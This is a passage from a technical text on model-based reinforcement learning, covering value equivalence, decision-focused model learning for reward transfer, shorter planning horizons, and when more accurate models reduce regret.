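One response is to train the model on what the planner needs. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey the many methods that try to do this. The central idea of several of them is *value equivalence*, which Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions $v$ if they give the same result in every one-step planning calculation. If the set includes all policies, this means

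$$\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Without discounting, the two forest pairs meet this definition for a value function in which crossing is worth 4. An attempt then adds $-2+0.5\times4=0$ under the learned pair and $-1+0.25\times4=0$ under the true one. If crossing is worth 6, an attempt adds 1 under the learned pair and 0.5 under the true one, so the pairs are no longer equivalent.

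A value-equivalent model can be simpler than an accurate one because, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes, it can leave out whatever does not affect the task. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that even in a random environment, a model that always predicts a single next state can be enough to make the right one-step decision. Suppose a move leads to a state worth 10 a quarter of the time and otherwise to a state worth nothing. A model could replace these two outcomes with one imaginary state worth 2.5.

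A value-equivalent model may transfer badly because it can confuse states that are equally valuable in the source. For example, if two clearings have the same value there, an action that leads to the left clearing nine times in ten, and otherwise to the right one, might lead left only one time in ten in the model. If the left clearing is worth 10 in the target and the right one nothing, the action is worth 9, but the model gives it a value of 1.

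Training a model against a broader set of value functions gives some protection when the value function changes in the target environment. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loss that takes the worst value error over a whole class of functions. If the class contains every function that changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance between states, the loss equals $C^2$ times the squared *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one must move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. A model with a small loss is nearly right for any value function in the class, including those it will meet in the target. But the loss does not account for a change in the dynamics themselves.

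Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an agent reuses a model for a new reward in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*. Decision-focused learning picks the model whose best plan gets the highest return in the true environment. In one of their tasks, a step moves the agent by 1.5 in one direction or by 5 in the other, but the model must use one step length for both. If the training reward depends only on the first direction, decision-focused learning chooses a step length near 1.5. The new reward adds a steep penalty for going past 13 in the second direction. An agent at 10 in that direction expects a step to take it to 11.5, but it lands at 15. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training learns the average step length, 3.25, so the agent expects to reach 13.25 and avoids the step.

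The robust version of decision-focused learning chooses a model that does well on average over a range of rewards while still doing well on the training reward. In a cancer simulator where the reward balances tumour shrinkage against side effects, it led to better policies than either maximum likelihood or the ordinary decision-focused method. Its predictions were much worse than maximum likelihood's, with a typical error in drug concentration of 1.70 compared with 0.14. The model overestimated the concentration late in treatment and when the level was already high, which made the planner hold back doses. For patients limited to four to six doses, the robust model's plans shrank the tumour's diameter by about 35 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary decision-focused model.

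An inaccurate model was useful here because Sharma and colleagues restricted it to a linear form, which cannot represent the true dynamics. Their method also needs the true simulator during training and the range of rewards to expect. An agent with only source demonstrations has neither for its target environment. Maximum likelihood is a more cautious choice for such an agent because it does not tie the model to one reward.

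### Planning less far ahead

An agent can also limit the damage from a poor model by planning over a shorter horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount that defines the task from the discount used for planning. The earlier choice between two machines shows how a lower planning discount can help. At a discount of 0.99, slightly wrong models made the agent prefer machine B and lose 98 of a possible 100. With the same models and a planning discount of 0.5, the agent estimates that machine A is worth 1.81 and machine B 0.32, so it picks A and has zero regret at the true discount.

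Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against overfitting. With a known reward, a planning discount of zero allows only one optimal policy (barring ties), whatever the transition model. As the discount rises, more policies become optimal under some transition model, and errors in the estimated model have more ways to mislead the planner. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a true discount $\gamma$, a planning discount $\gamma_p$ and $n$ samples of each state and action, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

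$$\text{Regret}\le\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_p)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_p)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,N(\gamma_p)}{\delta}}$$

where $N(\gamma_p)$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the price of short-sightedness and the second the price of a poor model. The formula explains the trade-off but is too loose to choose a discount with. At a true discount of 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times $R_{\max}$, when no policy can lose more than 100 times.

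In 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount of 0.99, the planning discount that minimised regret averaged less than 0.65, even with 50 recorded trajectories. It rose with the amount of data in almost every problem. Jiang and colleagues also chose the discount by cross-validation, planning on one part of the data and scoring the plan on the rest, and came close to the best fixed discount at every data size. In transfer, cross-validation would guard against too little source data but not against changed dynamics, because the held-out data also come from the source. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adjusts the planning horizon state by state, shortening it where the model's errors accumulate faster.

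A short horizon suits problems like Jiang's, where every action brings an immediate reward, but is much less suitable when the reward lies at a distant goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested robots on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. The planner predicted five steps ahead and scored each plan by how close it came to a target. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend how far it could guide the robot. Even with the real simulator as a perfect predictor, success fell from 92 to 41 per cent when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The learned model achieved 40 per cent at twenty steps, so nearly all the failure came from the short horizon and the way plans were scored. For distant goals, predicting all the way to the goal raised success from 23 to 47 per cent, although prediction errors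 had more time to build up.

Planning less far ahead carries another risk when the reward is learned, because potential shaping that is harmless at the discount factor the learner assumed can mislead the agent at a lower one, as in the example with states X and Y. It would be better to remove the shaping first, or to use a reward restricted to features such as the goal.

### When better models should help

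What matters in all these cases is the estimated difference in value between the plans the agent is choosing from. If a correction moves the estimated difference between two plans towards the true one without overshooting, any resulting switch is to the better plan. Correcting the forest's success probability alone moved the estimate from the true difference of 2 in favour of the forest to 2 in favour of the detour. More accurate models should therefore reduce regret under four conditions:

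1. The old errors concerned states and actions that the optimal policy or the transferred policy visits in the target. More data about the source's roads will not help an agent decide whether to enter the forest.
2. Both models improve together, or their errors did not offset each other. Joint estimation, as in SERD, changes both at once, though its transfer test measured likelihood and not regret. An agent that corrects its source dynamics later should refit the reward to the old demonstrations.
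3. The corrected part of the reward matters under the target's dynamics. Learning how much better X is than Y is useless where every action leads to X.
4. The improvement is large enough to change an action. An agent can check this in part before it acts, by planning with several pairs of models that fit its data. If every pair leads to the same plan, more source data of the same kind will probably not change it.
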